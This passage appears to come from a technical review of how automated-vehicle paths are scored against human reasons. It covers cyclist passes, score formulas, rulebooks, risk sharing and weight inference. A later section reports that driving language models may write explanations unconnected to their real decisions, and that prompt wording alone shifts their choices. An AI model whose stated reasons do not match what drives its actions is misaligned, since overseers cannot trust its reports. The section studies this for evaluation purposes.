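where $t$ is the time taken so far, $s$ is the distance covered and $v$ is the speed at which the car could otherwise have driven. Cars that follow the cyclist at 7 m and at 13 m then have the same delay, as they should. The score could stay at 1 while the passenger still has time to spare and fall once the delay will make them late.

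### A car close behind

The field test is a better source for the cyclist's score. In *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist* (Oskina, Farah and colleagues, 2023), 25 experienced cyclists, with an average age of 25, rode along a quiet 200 m stretch of road on the Delft campus. A car followed them, and on some rides it overtook them after 20 seconds. A person always drove the car, but on some rides it carried a "self-driving" sticker and the researchers told the cyclists it was driving itself. After each ride, the cyclists rated the risk they felt on a scale of 100.

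The car always followed at 3 m, and each cyclist gave only one rating per ride. The experiment therefore can't show that cyclists start to feel uncomfortable at 8 m or after 5 seconds. Both limits are guesses, even though the paper presents them as based on this study.

Some evidence supports including time. Towards the end of the rides on which the car only followed, cyclists sped up and began to look over their shoulders, which led to loss of balance and brought them closer to the kerb. This is a good reason to expect that a long wait behind a cyclist is worse than a short one.

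However, the decline in the formula is far steeper than anything in the ratings. After 20 seconds at 3 m, the cyclist's score is

$$e^{-0.2 \times 5} \times e^{-0.2 \times 15} = 0.37 \times 0.05 \approx 0.02$$

In Oskina and colleagues' statistical model, a supposedly self-driving car following at that distance raised perceived risk by only about 5.5 points out of 100, compared with riding alone at the same level of trust. People may well feel safer in an experiment on a closed road than in traffic, but the study still does not support a score close to zero.

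The same distance in metres also gives a different time gap at different speeds. The cyclists in Delft rode at about 18 km/h, so the car 3 m behind them was 0.6 seconds behind. The simulated cyclist rides at 5 km/h, roughly walking pace, so a car 8 m behind is almost six seconds behind. A limit in seconds would be easier to apply across speeds, as long as the evaluator also set a minimum distance for very slow traffic.

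### A car alongside

The cyclist's score uses the same 8 m limit whether the car is behind the cyclist or alongside, but real passes are much closer than 8 m. Kleve Police's *Short distance between car and cyclist* gives the legal minimum in Germany as 1.5 m in towns and 2 m outside them. Many drivers leave less. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports an average clearance of 1.69 m, with a third of passes under 5 feet (1.52 m) and the closest at 0.88 m. In test rides for Salzburg Research's *Making cycling safer in constricted road conditions*, the median clearance on almost every route was between 1.0 and 1.3 m.

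An evaluator therefore needs a score that changes a lot between about 1 m and 2 m, but this one hardly changes. A pass at 1.0 m has a safety score of $e^{-0.2 \times 7} = 0.25$, and a pass at 1.5 m scores $e^{-0.2 \times 6.5} = 0.27$. A car that touched the cyclist would score 0.20. If $d$ is the distance between the centres of the car and the cyclist rather than the gap between them, the scores are somewhat higher but just as close together.

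A pass that most cyclists would probably find considerate also fails badly on the cyclist's score. Suppose the cyclist rides half a metre from the edge of the simulated road, with handlebars 0.6 m wide. A car 1.8 m wide could leave the 2 m gap that German law requires outside towns by crossing the centre line by 1.1 m. The policymaker's score would be 0.96, but the cyclist's would be between 0.30 and 0.38, depending on how the software measured the distance.

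Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*, fitted a curve to cyclists' own judgements. Eight men rode instrumented bicycles on two rural roads in Valencia, Spain. Each time a car overtook them, they pressed one of five buttons to rate the risk they felt, from very low to very high. The 100 passes in the data had an average clearance of 1.88 m and an average speed of 69 km/h.

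The model gives the probability of each rating. For a car that passes without slowing down first, with no oncoming traffic, the middle estimates of its coefficients give

$$P(\text{one of the two lowest risk ratings}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.21 + 4.00c - 0.23v)}}$$

where $c$ is the clearance in metres and $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. Since this probability lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the pass gets better, it could serve as a reason score. The table compares it with the published safety score for a car passing at 70 km/h.

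| Clearance | Published safety score | Probability of a low risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 m | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| 2.0 m | 0.30 | 0.98 |

With the fitted curve, an acceptance threshold of 0.7 would flag passes closer than about 1.3 m at this speed. The threshold would mean a 70% chance that a typical cyclist feels little risk. Because the formula includes speed, an evaluator can also see that a car going 10 km/h faster needs about 16 cm more clearance to get the same rating.

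Eight young men are a small sample for a general rule. They also differed so much that a one-standard-deviation difference between riders affected the ratings as much as about 0.7 m of clearance. The passes were much faster than those on the simulated road, where the limit is 30 km/h. At 30 km/h the formula gives a 91% chance of a low rating even with 1.0 m of clearance, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on that figure because it is so far from most of the data.

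Evidence from slower traffic suggests that cyclists want more room than that. Strelow, in *Real vs. simulated*, collected comfort ratings from 38 cyclists as vehicles overtook them in a city, and safety ratings from 50 people in a bicycle simulator that varied the clearance from 1.0 to 2.0 m. Ratings in both settings improved with clearance, particularly beyond 1.5 m, whereas in the Spanish model at 70 km/h most of the improvement comes before 1.5 m. This difference may arise because cyclists need more space to feel comfortable than to avoid feeling at risk.

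People in the car have different worries from cyclists. Rasch and colleagues also asked 18 drivers to rate their discomfort after overtaking a robot cyclist on a Swedish test track, in some trials with an inflatable car coming the other way. Discomfort was higher when there was an oncoming vehicle, especially one with a low time-to-collision. By the central estimates, an oncoming vehicle stops adding to discomfort when it is about 11 seconds away. Clearance to the cyclist had no clear effect, so passengers' ratings would be a poor substitute for cyclists' ratings. The published driver's score leaves out oncoming traffic, the main source of these drivers' discomfort.

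These results favour splitting the cyclist's score into one for following and one for passing. The following score would depend on the gap behind the cyclist and how long it lasts, and the passing score would depend on clearance and speed. The Spanish data could provide a first version of the passing score for rural roads, but the following score would need a new experiment that varied the gap and asked for ratings more than once per ride.

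### Risk that builds up and fades

Under the published formulas, a score that has fallen because of time returns to 1 as soon as the car moves far enough away. People probably don't recover that quickly. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-grounded way to model how a feeling of risk rises and falls.

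They showed 2,164 people short video clips of an automated car on a motorway, for example when another vehicle merged in front and braked hard. After each clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment, which produced 141,628 ratings of 105 events. The researchers then estimated a continuous risk curve for each event:

$$r(t) = \sum_i a_i\, g(t - \tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the time of a moment in the script, such as the start of a lane change or of braking. The function $g$ rises quickly and falls more slowly, and $a_i$ is how strongly people reacted to that moment. The researchers set the possible shapes of $g$ using a separate driving-simulator study, in which 25 people reported their perceived risk continuously on a handset.

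He and colleagues tested the method on nine simulator events that they had not used to set the shapes. For each event, they kept only the first and last values and the highest rating in each of three six-second segments, then reconstructed the rest of the curve. The typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is a good result, but the method only had to fill in a curve between known ratings, and all nine events involved the same kind of merging and braking. The test does not show that the method could predict people's reactions to a new kind of manoeuvre.

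The curves distinguish a short fright from a long period of unease, which a single peak rating can't do. Overtaking a cyclist is likely to produce a brief peak, while six minutes of close following may produce less discomfort at any moment but more in total. He and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. The network relied more on signs of conflict while risk was rising and more on signs of stability while risk was falling, so one fixed formula for both phases may be too simple.

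This model can't replace the cyclist's score, because the participants judged motorway driving from the point of view of someone in the automated car, and no cyclists were involved. It would be more useful as the basis for a score of how safe the passenger feels, which the published set lacks. A model of the cyclist's feelings could use the same method, with videos or simulator rides from the cyclist's position.

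### Changing the constants

Suryana's dissertation keeps the original limits and suggests that future work learn acceptance thresholds from human data. Until someone does, an evaluator can at least check how much the results depend on each constant. The table below shows the results with $k$ halved and doubled and everything else unchanged.

| Result | $k = 0.1$ | $k = 0.2$ | $k = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
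| Close following before the driver's score falls to 0.7 | 13.6 s | 11.8 s | 10.9 s |
| Policymaker's score in the middle of the oncoming lane | 0.84 | 0.705 | 0.50 |
| Cyclist's safety score for a pass at 1.0 m | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Cyclist's safety score for a pass at 1.5 m | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The driver's result is fairly stable, moving by less than two seconds in either direction. The policymaker's result is fragile, because raising $k$ from 0.2 to 0.204 is enough to flag the car in the oncoming lane. That score can't support a conclusion about legality without better grounds for the value of $k$.

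With an 8 m limit, the scores of the two passes differ by at most 0.03 for any value of $k$. To widen the gap, the designer has to change the limit. If it were 2 m and $k$ were 1, for example, the pass at 1.0 m would score 0.37 and the pass at 1.5 m would score 0.61.

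## Combining the scores and ranking possible paths

Once each reason has a score at each moment of a drive, an evaluator must still decide which of several possible paths was best. The cyclist may do best on one path, the passenger on another and the road authority on a third. In the companion study, Suryana and colleagues combine the scores into a single number for each path and choose the path with the highest number. Other researchers rank the reasons or set a minimum score for everyone. These methods can lead to different manoeuvres even when the scores are identical.

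### From moments to a total

The calculation starts by averaging each reason score over the path. If $f_{ib}(t_l)$ is the score of stakeholder $i$ for reason $b$ at time step $l$, then the path's score for that reason is

$$F_{ib} = \frac{1}{p+1}\sum_{l=0}^{p} f_{ib}(t_l)$$

where the path has $p+1$ time steps. A stakeholder with several reasons gets a weighted average of them, using weights $\alpha_{ib}$ that add up to 1:

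$$S_i = \sum_b \alpha_{ib} F_{ib}$$

The evaluator then combines the stakeholders, using stakeholder weights $w_i$ that also add up to 1, and multiplies the result by a balance function $B$:

$$S = B \sum_i w_i S_i$$

The balance function lowers the total when the weights are uneven. Suryana and colleagues added it because a system that structurally ignores a relevant person's reasons does not meet the tracking condition.

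The test didn't use the weights on each stakeholder's reasons, because each of the three stakeholders had only one reason. The cyclist's safety and comfort were multiplied into a single score. Treating them as two equally weighted reasons would average them instead, so if both were 0.5, the score would be 0.5 rather than 0.25.

### The test with four paths

The test begins when a low score triggers a search for a new path. The car can then overtake the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap gets the highest total and staying behind gets the lowest.

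Suryana and colleagues describe the small-gap path as showing limited concern for the cyclist and the policymaker. It probably scored highest because the cyclist's score changes little with passing distance. Suppose the cyclist rides 1.25 m from the edge of the road and the car passes leaving a 1 m gap. The car's centre stays just on its own side of the line, so the policymaker's score is 1.00, and the cyclist's safety score is about 0.31. If the car moves out to the middle of the opposite lane, the policymaker's score falls to 0.705 and the cyclist's rises to 0.45. The cyclist gains 0.14 and the policymaker loses 0.30, so with equal weights the extra room lowers the total.

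Suryana and colleagues then varied the weights. The path with the small gap ranked first when the driver had a large weight, the path with the large gap when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker did. In the conference version of the study, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) stress that small shifts in the weights can change the chosen path.

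Sudden changes like this are unavoidable when a car must choose among a few distinct paths. Where the choice switches from one path to another, the two have equal total scores, even though the manoeuvres may be very different for the cyclist. An evaluator should therefore report the top-ranked path, its margin over the second, and how much the weights would have to change to reverse their order.

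### What the balance function can and cannot do

The balance function compares the weights with an ideal set $w_i^*$, which is normally an equal share for everyone:

$$B = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right)\min_i\left(\frac{w_i}{w_i^*}\right)$$

The bracketed term shrinks as the weights move away from the ideal. The last factor depends on whoever has the smallest share relative to the ideal, and falls to zero if anyone has no weight.

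For a given set of weights, the balance function multiplies every path's total by the same number, so it cannot change which path ranks highest. If the cyclist's weight is 0.01, all the totals will be very low, but the car will still choose almost as if the cyclist weren't there. If the weight is exactly zero, every total is zero and the method cannot choose between the paths.

Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants strict compliance with traffic rules may sometimes have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. Changing the ideal shares would raise or lower all the totals together, but the car would still take the same path. A designer who already knows the ideal shares could use them as the weights, which would make $B$ always 1.

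The function does affect comparisons between different sets of weights, and comparisons with a fixed threshold. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, even a path with perfect scores for everyone gets a total of 0.60. An evaluator who applied the 0.7 acceptance threshold to the total would reject every path.

There is also an arithmetical discrepancy. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper gives $B = 0.487$. The weights differ from one third by 0.133, 0.267 and 0.133, so the root mean square difference is 0.189. The denominator is 0.577, and the printed formula gives

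$$B = \left(1 - \frac{0.189}{0.577}\right) \times 0.6 = 0.404$$

Leaving out the denominator gives $(1 - 0.189) \times 0.6 = 0.487$, the published value. Suryana's dissertation, published in June 2026, repeats both the formula and the value. The error does not change the ranking of the four paths, but anyone reproducing the totals for unequal weights would need to know whether the software included the denominator.

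### Short lapses and long waits

Averaging a score over time can hide a brief drop. If the cyclist's score is 0.5 during a 3-second pass and 1 for the rest of an 18-second drive, the average is still 0.92.

The result also depends on when the evaluator stops scoring. Scores return to 1 after the pass, so an overtake that scores 0.4 for 3 seconds averages 0.70 over 6 seconds and 0.94 over 30 seconds. A longer test therefore raises the average for any overtake, even a frightening one.

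The dissertation treats the average as one option and mentions weighted sums and accumulated costs as alternatives. Another option is to score a path by its worst moment. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 driving rules, does this by default for clearance from other vehicles. Adding up all the clearance violations instead changed the benchmark's ranking of only six pairs of paths, and its agreement with human preferences stayed at about 81%.

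The choice between the average and the worst moment could matter much more behind the cyclist, because scoring by the worst moment alone treats one second at 0.6 the same as six minutes. Both are easy to report, and they measure different things.

### The same scores under three methods

The table gives illustrative scores for the four paths. They assume a cyclist's score that properly registers clearance, unlike the published one.

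| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal-weight average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Medium gap | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Large gap | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

A weighted sum with equal weights picks the small gap. Choosing the path whose lowest score is highest picks the medium gap. A strict ranking of the people compares the paths on the most important person's score and uses the next person's score only to break a tie. It picks the large gap if the cyclist is ranked first, and staying behind if the policymaker is. The same scores can therefore lead to any of these four paths, depending on how they are combined.

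The weighted sum is sensitive to the choice of weights here too. With weights of 0.3 for the policymaker, 0.3 for the driver and 0.4 for the cyclist, the large gap wins by 0.73 to 0.72. If the driver and cyclist have equal weights, staying behind wins only when the policymaker's weight exceeds 0.76. At a weight of 0.77, the balance function would be about 0.16, so the winning path would have a total of 0.14.

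No choice of weights makes the medium gap win. Averaging the small-gap and large-gap scores gives 0.70, 0.875 and 0.625, which are at least as good for everyone as the medium-gap scores, so one of those two paths always does at least as well as the medium gap. This is a general limitation of weighted sums, which can fail to select a compromise that nobody likes best but everyone can tolerate. It may have affected the original test too, since Suryana and colleagues describe regions of weights where each of the other three paths wins, but none where the medium gap does.

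The lowest-score method finds such compromises, but it counts only the worst-off person's score. If the cyclist already had the lowest score, a path that reduced it by 0.01 would rank lower, even if it greatly benefited the driver and policymaker.

An evaluator can instead set a minimum score for everyone and use the weighted sum to rank only the paths that meet it. With a minimum of 0.5, the medium and large gaps remain, and the large gap ranks first with 0.72 to the medium gap's 0.70. With a minimum of 0.7, no path remains, so the evaluator needs another rule for choosing the least bad path.

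The result also depends on which paths the planner generates, because the method can only choose among those. Suppose a fifth path stays well behind the cyclist and scores 1.00 for the policymaker, 0.20 for the driver and 1.00 for the cyclist. It wins under either ranking, and with equal weights it comes a close second to the small gap.

### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a more flexible way to rank paths, developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, an American company. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order of priority. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

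In one rulebook example, a car is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle and can only get around it by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding a collision ranks above respecting the line, so the car crosses. If crossing would cause a collision with an oncoming vehicle, and the rulebook ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

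Another of their tests is closer to the cyclist case. The researchers planned a car's path past a stationary vehicle under two rulebooks. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close.

In both rulebooks, a rule against being blocked ranked above clearance and lane-keeping, so waiting was never a serious option. In the cyclist case, a designer would have to decide whether someone riding at 5 km/h counts as a blockage. If so, the car overtakes however the other two rules are ranked, so this seemingly technical decision can settle whether it passes the cyclist or waits.

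A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. If it does not rank clearance against lane-keeping, a wide pass over the line and a close pass within the lane are incomparable. A planner still has to choose a path, and Censi and colleagues expect developers to add priorities until the order is complete. An evaluator can leave the two paths unranked and report that they involve a conflict that has not yet been settled.

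Rules of equal rank can be merged into a single weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) therefore treats weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank, and strict rankings as the case in which no two rules share a rank. A designer using a rulebook still has to choose the weights for rules of equal rank.

Ordinary weights also cannot always reproduce a strict ranking. Chang and colleagues use a summary measure that gives each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. Three rules in strict order get weights of 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking both of the others. These weights reproduce the ranking when each rule is either broken or not. With the graded scores in the table and the order policymaker, cyclist, driver, the small gap comes first under the same weights, by 0.76 to 0.74, although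 staying behind comes first under the strict ranking.

### When a tiny violation outweighs everything else

Under a strict ranking of rules, the smallest difference on the top rule outweighs any difference on the lower ones. If one way of passing gives 1 cm more clearance but takes a minute longer, a car that ranks clearance first must choose it.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids this by giving each rule a threshold. Below the threshold, all paths count as equally good on that rule, and the lower-ranked rules can decide between them. The method also allows for uncertainty about what other people will do. It replaces the violation $r$ with a measure of its risk $\rho$, such as the expected value or the worst case, and counts only the excess over the threshold $\gamma$:

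$$r_{\text{risk}} = \max(\rho(r) - \gamma,\ 0)$$

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car driving at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. The car can keep going, slow down gently, brake hard to a stop or move 1 m sideways. Gentle braking sounds like the cautious choice, but in the example some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. It raises the chance of a collision from 0.1% to 1%, although a collision would be less severe. Measuring severity by the square of the impact speed gives an expected violation of

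$$0.001 \times 225 = 0.225 \quad\text{for keeping speed}, \qquad 0.01 \times 175 = 1.75 \quad\text{for slowing gently}$$

Keeping speed therefore scores better on expected value, while slowing gently scores better in the worst case. Any of the four manoeuvres can rank first, depending on the risk measure and the thresholds. A 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable under one setting, so the car can keep its speed. Under a stricter setting, it must either stop or move over, depending on the threshold for leaving the lane.

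The cyclist case shows the same effect. Suppose the order is cyclist, driver, policymaker, which was the most common order in the expert interviews, and any cyclist score at or above the threshold counts as good enough. The small gap ranks first with a threshold of 0.4, the medium gap with 0.5 and the large gap with 0.7. Thresholds stop trivial differences from dominating the ranking, but setting the threshold then becomes much of the ethical choice, and readers of the ranking may not notice it.

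### How well rankings match people's preferences

Priorities matter only when rules conflict, which may be fairly rare. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tested two planning methods based on ranked rules in 150 simulated scenarios built from Waymo recordings. Both methods satisfied all five rules in most scenarios, and they tied in 117.

Chang and colleagues tested their rankings against the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people compared pairs of possible paths in 92 scenarios. They put rules on collisions and other immediate dangers in the top group, followed by rules on compliance with the road layout. The rankings matched the majority preference for 81% of pairs. A machine-learning model trained on the same dataset reached 82%, and the typical participant agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

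Giving each scenario its own order of priorities raised agreement to 86%. Some of this gain may reflect overfitting, since the researchers chose each order using preferences from the same scenario. But one example suggests that a fixed order has a weakness. When pedestrians walked close to the car, the default ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, while most participants wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that it mattered who had caused the lack of space.

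The result has little bearing on waiting behind a cyclist, because the researchers left out the rules on progress and passenger comfort, which they could not test with the dataset. Their default order ranks keeping to the correct side of the road far above making progress, so the car would probably stay behind the cyclist indefinitely.

The details of a rule can also matter as much as its rank. Chang and colleagues normally require the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When they checked only the car's centre, as the Delft policymaker's score appears to do, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

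### Sharing out the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare paths by the risk they impose on each road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their harm model uses the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle of impact, and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles. For each road user, the planner takes the highest risk at any point along the path, so low risk elsewhere on the path doesn't offset a dangerous moment.

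It then combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk across everyone, $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ gives less weight to risks to people who are responsible for creating them, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The planner adds penalties for discomfort and slow progress, then picks the path with the lowest total.

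Before this weighing, the planner excludes paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car behind a group of cyclists on a road with a double line. Overtaking would be too risky and staying behind is possible, so the car stays behind. If overtaking were safe enough, the double line would not directly affect the four principles, which concern only risk. Traffic rules affect them only through responsibility.

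The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Cyclists faced higher risks from a selfish version of the software than from the ethical one, according to *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the choice of principles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objection as being that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Suryana and colleagues cite the same paper's complaint that the method doesn't make clear how it resolves such conflicts.

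The conflict can be serious. For example, path A might carry a risk of 0.01 for the car's passenger and 0.05 for the cyclist, while path B carries a risk of 0.05 for both. If the planner added only the average risk and the difference in risk, with equal weights, and chose the path with the lowest total, path A would total $0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07$ and path B would total $0.05 + 0 = 0.05$. It would choose path B, which makes the passenger less safe without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A small enough weight on the difference avoids the result here, but that weight needs a justification.

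Geisslinger and colleagues give a partial answer. They argue that no single principle is enough, and they leave the weights adjustable for different cultures and uses. They accept that the principles conflict and use the weights to resolve the conflict, so they don't answer the complaint that nobody has justified the weights.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the automated car's point of view. A manoeuvre can look safe from the car but dangerous to someone who cannot see the car properly, such as a cyclist it is approaching from behind. Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do, and ran it in 683 simulated scenarios.

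When the planner balanced everyone's risks, the risk to every other road user was 8% to 22% lower than when it considered only the car's risk, while the car's risk rose by 7% to 9%. A version that considered only other people's risks produced the highest total risk because it put the car in so much danger. This supports counting everyone, including the people in the car. However, the other road users' uncertainty was set by hand, and those road users did not react to the car.

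### Who could set the weights

Neither Suryana's dissertation nor the earlier paper recommends particular weights. Equal weights are a starting point, and the dissertation leaves it to future research to derive better ones from evidence.

Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities, which concern safety and liability. These regulations would be national or even global and would follow public debate. Manufacturers would decide the remaining priorities and might learn some of them from driving data. In 2019 nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. That is few enough groups for a public debate, which could hardly deal with 200 separate weights.

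Kirchmair and Paulo also want the public to decide, at least in crash dilemmas. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes their book as calling on "we the people" to make those choices. In the cyclist case, leaving the decision to a road authority has an additional problem, because the authority would be deciding how much its own rule counts against the other reasons. Letting passengers choose has the same problem, with worse consequences for cyclists.

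Even if people agreed that the cyclist matters most, followed by the driver and then the policymaker, this would not determine the weights. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 fit that order, and so do weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With the scores in the table, the small gap ranks first under the first set of weights, and the large gap ranks first under the second.

The meaning of the weights also depends on the score formulas. If the cyclist's score changes by only 0.02 between a close pass and a comfortable one, even a large weight will have little effect on passing distance. Doubling the range of that score has the same effect on the choice as doubling its weight relative to the others. Scores with equal weights can therefore have unequal influence, and asking people to rate the importance of cyclists from 1 to 10 won't produce usable numbers. It would be better to show people complete manoeuvres,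 ask which they prefer, and infer the weights from their answers.

### Working backwards from choices

Suryana and colleagues propose working backwards from a car's decision to find which weights could explain it. They suggest that authorities could use the framework when approving a vehicle, without needing the vehicle's source code.

If a car always picks the highest weighted sum, each choice rules out some weights. Suppose it takes the large gap when the small gap was available. Subtracting the two rows of the table gives

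$$0.45\,w_{\text{cyclist}} \geq 0.40\,w_{\text{policymaker}} + 0.15\,w_{\text{driver}}$$

If the policymaker and driver have equal weights, the cyclist's weight must be at least 0.38. One choice leaves a wide range of possible weights, and further choices in different situations narrow that range. The balance function cancels out of these comparisons, so it cannot be inferred from any number of choices.

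The evaluator can infer more from a car that stays behind, because staying behind outscores the small-gap path only if the driver's weight is at most 0.12. But a planner that never crosses a double line would make the same choice without weighing anyone's reasons. Inferring weights from the choice assumes that the car weighed those reasons. To test that assumption, the evaluator needs the car's choices in other situations, such as on the same road with a broken line.

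No set of weights can explain why a car or a human driver would pick the medium gap from the table. An evaluator who sees that choice therefore knows that either the scores are wrong or the choice did not come from a weighted sum.

Researchers can infer rankings in a similar way. Chang and colleagues start with a default order, swap the priorities of two groups of rules whenever this improves agreement with people's stated preferences, and stop when no swap helps. Their search converged within two rounds and did as well as checking every possible order. They still describe learning priorities accurately from data as an unsolved problem.

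The weights also depend on whose choices supply the data. Weights inferred from recordings of drivers overtaking cyclists would reflect the priorities of those drivers, including the ones who pass too close, without any input from the cyclists.

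## Testing driving models whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Ranking paths by their reason scores requires a planner that generates several paths, but many newer systems produce only one. A vision-language model takes in images and text and returns text, which can include a decision such as "overtake" or "stay behind". A vision-language-action model also returns a trajectory. Either can write a fluent explanation of why the car should wait behind a cyclist.

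An evaluator can still calculate reason scores for the path such a car drives, but has no rejected paths to compare it with. Running the model repeatedly produces a range of paths, which shows how much its output varies but not which options it compared.

A model's written explanation is not reliable evidence of why it chose a trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, notes that some produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without the trajectory depending on the text. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, point out that annotators often write the explanations used for training after watching a recorded drive. A model trained on them may learn what people say about a manoeuvre without learning to choose manoeuvres for those reasons. For example, it could write that it is waiting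 because of the double line when it is waiting because its training data contained few overtakes.

### The CARE-Drive procedure

CARE-Drive tests reason-responsiveness in the cyclist case by changing the prompt or the scene and comparing the model's decisions. The model receives a dashboard image from the CARLA simulator and a written description that includes the speeds, the 10 m gap to the cyclist and how long the car has been following. It must choose between overtaking and staying behind, and explain its choice.

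If $S$ is the scene, $R$ the stated reasons, $T$ the way the prompt asks the model to think and $L$ the permitted length of the explanation, the test compares two decisions:

$$D^{(0)} = f(S, I(\varnothing, T, L)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D^{(+R)} = f(S, I(R, T, L))$$

Here $f$ is the model and $I$ is the instruction. Only the stated reasons differ between the two. These reasons are the thirteen categories from the expert interviews, written as a policy. Avoiding physical harm always comes first, and the model has to weigh the other reasons against each other.

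The procedure has three parts:

1. Fix the prompt. The researchers tried three models and three ways of asking: for a direct answer, for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought), or for a comparison of the two options and their consequences (tree-of-thought). They looked for a combination that gave consistent decisions and agreed with the experts.
2. Compare decisions with and without the stated reasons, using the same scene. The results also helped to choose the prompt.
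3. Keep the chosen prompt and vary the situation, to see which facts change the decision.

The first comparison used an empty opposite lane and a car that had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds. Without stated reasons, none of the three GPT-4.1 models overtook in any of its 30 runs, whichever way the researchers asked. With the reasons, the number of overtakes out of 30 was:

| Prompt with reasons | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
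|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Comparing options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Suryana and colleagues also checked 360 explanations from the largest model, and all of them described crossing the line as illegal. A failure to recognise the rule therefore doesn't explain the overtakes.

### Varying the situation

For the third part, the researchers used the largest model, the option-comparing prompt and a scene with an oncoming car. They varied five things, which gave 120 combinations and 3,600 runs.

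They summarised the results with odds ratios. The odds of overtaking are the probability of overtaking divided by the probability of staying behind, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds. The last column below shows the fitted probability of overtaking when each change is made on its own, starting from 12.4%.

| Change | Odds ratio | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
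| Time-to-collision with the oncoming car rises from 1.7 s to 8.5 s | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A car is following behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following time rises from 12 s to 24 s | 0.95 (no significant effect) | 11.9% |
| The model may write only a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The fitted equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.953 + 3.015\,C + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L$$

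where $C$ is the time-to-collision and $F$ the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $B$, $U$ and $L$ are 1 if there is a car behind, the passenger is in a hurry, or the answer must be short, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the oncoming car is 5.1 seconds away, another car is behind, the passenger is in no hurry, the car has followed the cyclist for 18 seconds, and the answer can be any length. Both rescaled values are 0.5, so the right-hand side is

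$$-1.953 + 1.508 + 1.330 - 0.025 = 0.860$$

and the probability of overtaking is $1/(1+e^{-0.860}) = 70\%$. Asking for a short answer lowers it to 3.5%, although nothing on the road has changed.

The ratio of 20.4 covers the whole range of 6.8 seconds, so each extra second multiplies the odds by about 1.56. A car behind therefore has the same effect as three extra seconds before a collision. This is worrying because impatient traffic behind does not move the oncoming car further away.

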